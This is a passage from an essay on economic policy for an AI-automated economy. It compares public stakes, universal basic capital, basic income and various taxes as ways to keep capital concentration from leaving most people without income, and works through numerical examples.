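At an output of 1,000, a public half-stake in the company reproduces distribution A. Each of the 99 gets 5 units from the fund, and the controller gets 5 from the fund plus 500 from the other half of the company. The plan gives people more than a fixed minimum only once output grows. Like any fixed share of output, it would need a guaranteed minimum to protect people in bad years.

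### Cash or control of the capital

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. Philanthropy gives recipients the least control. Basic income comes next, and its recipients can influence companies only by voting for a government that taxes and regulates those companies.

A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens somewhat more control, because the state is also a shareholder and collects dividends wherever the company moves. Universal basic capital gives them more still, because they own the shares themselves and can vote them and receive dividends without going through the state. A switch that lets citizens shut equipment down would give them the most control.

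The ordering is not strict. A large fund under democratic control might influence a company more than millions of citizens with one share each would, and a plan that distributes non-voting shares gives people income but little say.

Trammell and Ho also ask why a government should hand out capital when it could give people cash and let them buy shares if they want. Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to give people money or food stamps. Giving cash respects the judgment of people who would rather spend it on something else.

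They give several reasons for providing capital anyway. People who grew up able to live on their wages may save too little for a world without wages. Concentrated capital may threaten everyone's political freedom, so a person who holds shares helps protect other people's freedom too. A public fund may also be able to invest in private companies that are closed to small investors.

In distribution A, the 99 may be unable to save, so the freedom to choose between spending and investing would have little value for them.

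### Which taxes keep working

Inequality also depends on which incomes a government taxes. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compared the main proposals in a single economic framework. They assume that output requires both physical capital, such as robots and computers, and cognitive work to direct it, and that more of one is of little use without more of the other. People or AI can do the cognitive work, and in the most advanced scenario AI can do all of it.

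In Growiec and colleagues' framework, AI software can expand until it uses all available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input that limits growth. The owners of physical capital eventually receive nearly all income, while the shares going to human work and AI software fall towards zero. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at physical capital would lastingly reduce inequality, and that the best are universal basic capital and a basic income that rises with capital income and draws on taxes on capital.

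A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, might work well at first but would later raise a smaller share of output. If AI software earns 30 percent of an output of 1,000 units, and later 3 percent of an output of 10,000, a 50 percent tax on that income raises 150 units both times, or 1.5 per person in a population of 100. If physical capital's share rises from 40 to 95 percent over the same period, a 20 percent tax on its income raises 80 units at first and 1,900 later.

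If profits move from model developers to the owners of chips, data centres and robots, a half stake in a company that only makes models could be worth little. Plans to take a stake in AI companies would then have to cover the owners of hardware too. By the same reasoning, a share of computing power might hold its value better than free access to a model.

Growiec and colleagues describe basic income by itself as neutral for inequality, because giving everyone the same sum leaves the differences between incomes unchanged. This is true of absolute gaps, but relative gaps would shrink. If each person in A received 10 more units from outside the community, the controller would have about 34 times as much as another person instead of 101 times. The source of the money still matters most, since a basic income paid for by taxing low wages could achieve very little.

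Basic capital and a basic income funded by capital taxes can produce the same after-tax incomes, but they have different weaknesses. People must not be able to sell or accumulate basic capital, or ownership would become concentrated again. Basic income leaves capital with its existing owners, who would have a reason to lobby for payments that grew more slowly than profits.

The framework describes tendencies and makes no numerical predictions. It assumes that people keep control of the AI and that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output. If a few companies kept the price of AI services high, software's share of income might stay higher than Growiec and colleagues expect, and a token tax would remain useful for longer. Growiec and colleagues also assume that ownership of capital won't become more concentrated if there are no new policies, whereas Trammell and Patel expect that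 it will.

A consumption tax is another possibility. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggesting that it could raise much of the money during the transition, because it discourages investment less than a tax on capital does. It would fail if AI systems used a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more machines.

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income in an AI-Automated Economy* (2025), Aran Nayebi estimated how capable AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income. If the public received 15 percent of the profits from AI capital and automation created no new jobs, AI would need to be about five or six times as productive as existing automation to fund a basic income worth 11 percent of output. If the public received 33 percent, three times would be enough.

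If output is 1,000 units, an income of 11 percent of output gives each person in the community only 1.1 units, so meeting Nayebi's threshold would not secure the minimum there. Nayebi also found that concentrated markets lower the threshold, because companies with little competition make larger profits. A government that depended on those profits to pay everyone would have a reason to protect those companies from competition.

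### Objections to public stakes and heavy taxes

The most common objection is that investors will build less if they expect to lose much of what they build. Suppose a data centre costs 100 units and returns 130. If investors expected the state to take half the company without payment once it was built, they would expect to get back 65 and lose 35, so they would not build it. Under a 50 percent tax on profit after costs, they would get back 115 and still gain 15. The objection is therefore much stronger against a stake taken without payment than against a tax that lets investors recover their costs. A surprise transfer of existing shares cannot discourage past investment, but investors might expect the state to do it again.

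The US Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. If the public bought half of every AI company at market price, it would gain only to the extent that the shares outperformed other uses of the money. Supporters could try to present the transfer as a tax payable in shares, as Altman's plan does, but courts would have to decide whether a one-time 50 percent tax amounted to a taking.

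Companies could also move abroad unless countries cooperated on taxes. Growiec and colleagues mention one proposal that bases each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a company could avoid contributing only by giup its customers there. This would work less well against a controller of AI who no longer needed customers.

Public ownership may create a conflict of interest too. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose income whenever it delayed a dangerous model. It could also use its votes to direct the company's AI for its own purposes, creating the concentrated power that a public stake was supposed to prevent. Giving the shares to citizens, or making the state's shares non-voting, would reduce this danger but leave the public with less control over the company.

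Another objection is that most of the gains will reach people anyway through better and cheaper products. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI followed the same pattern, a heavy tax on AI companies would fall on a small part of the gains and could delay the rest.

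But Nordhaus studied an economy in which companies competed and most adults earned wages. In distribution A the controller keeps half of everything, so competition has not passed most of the gains on to the 99. Cheaper products would also do little to help them buy positional goods such as land.
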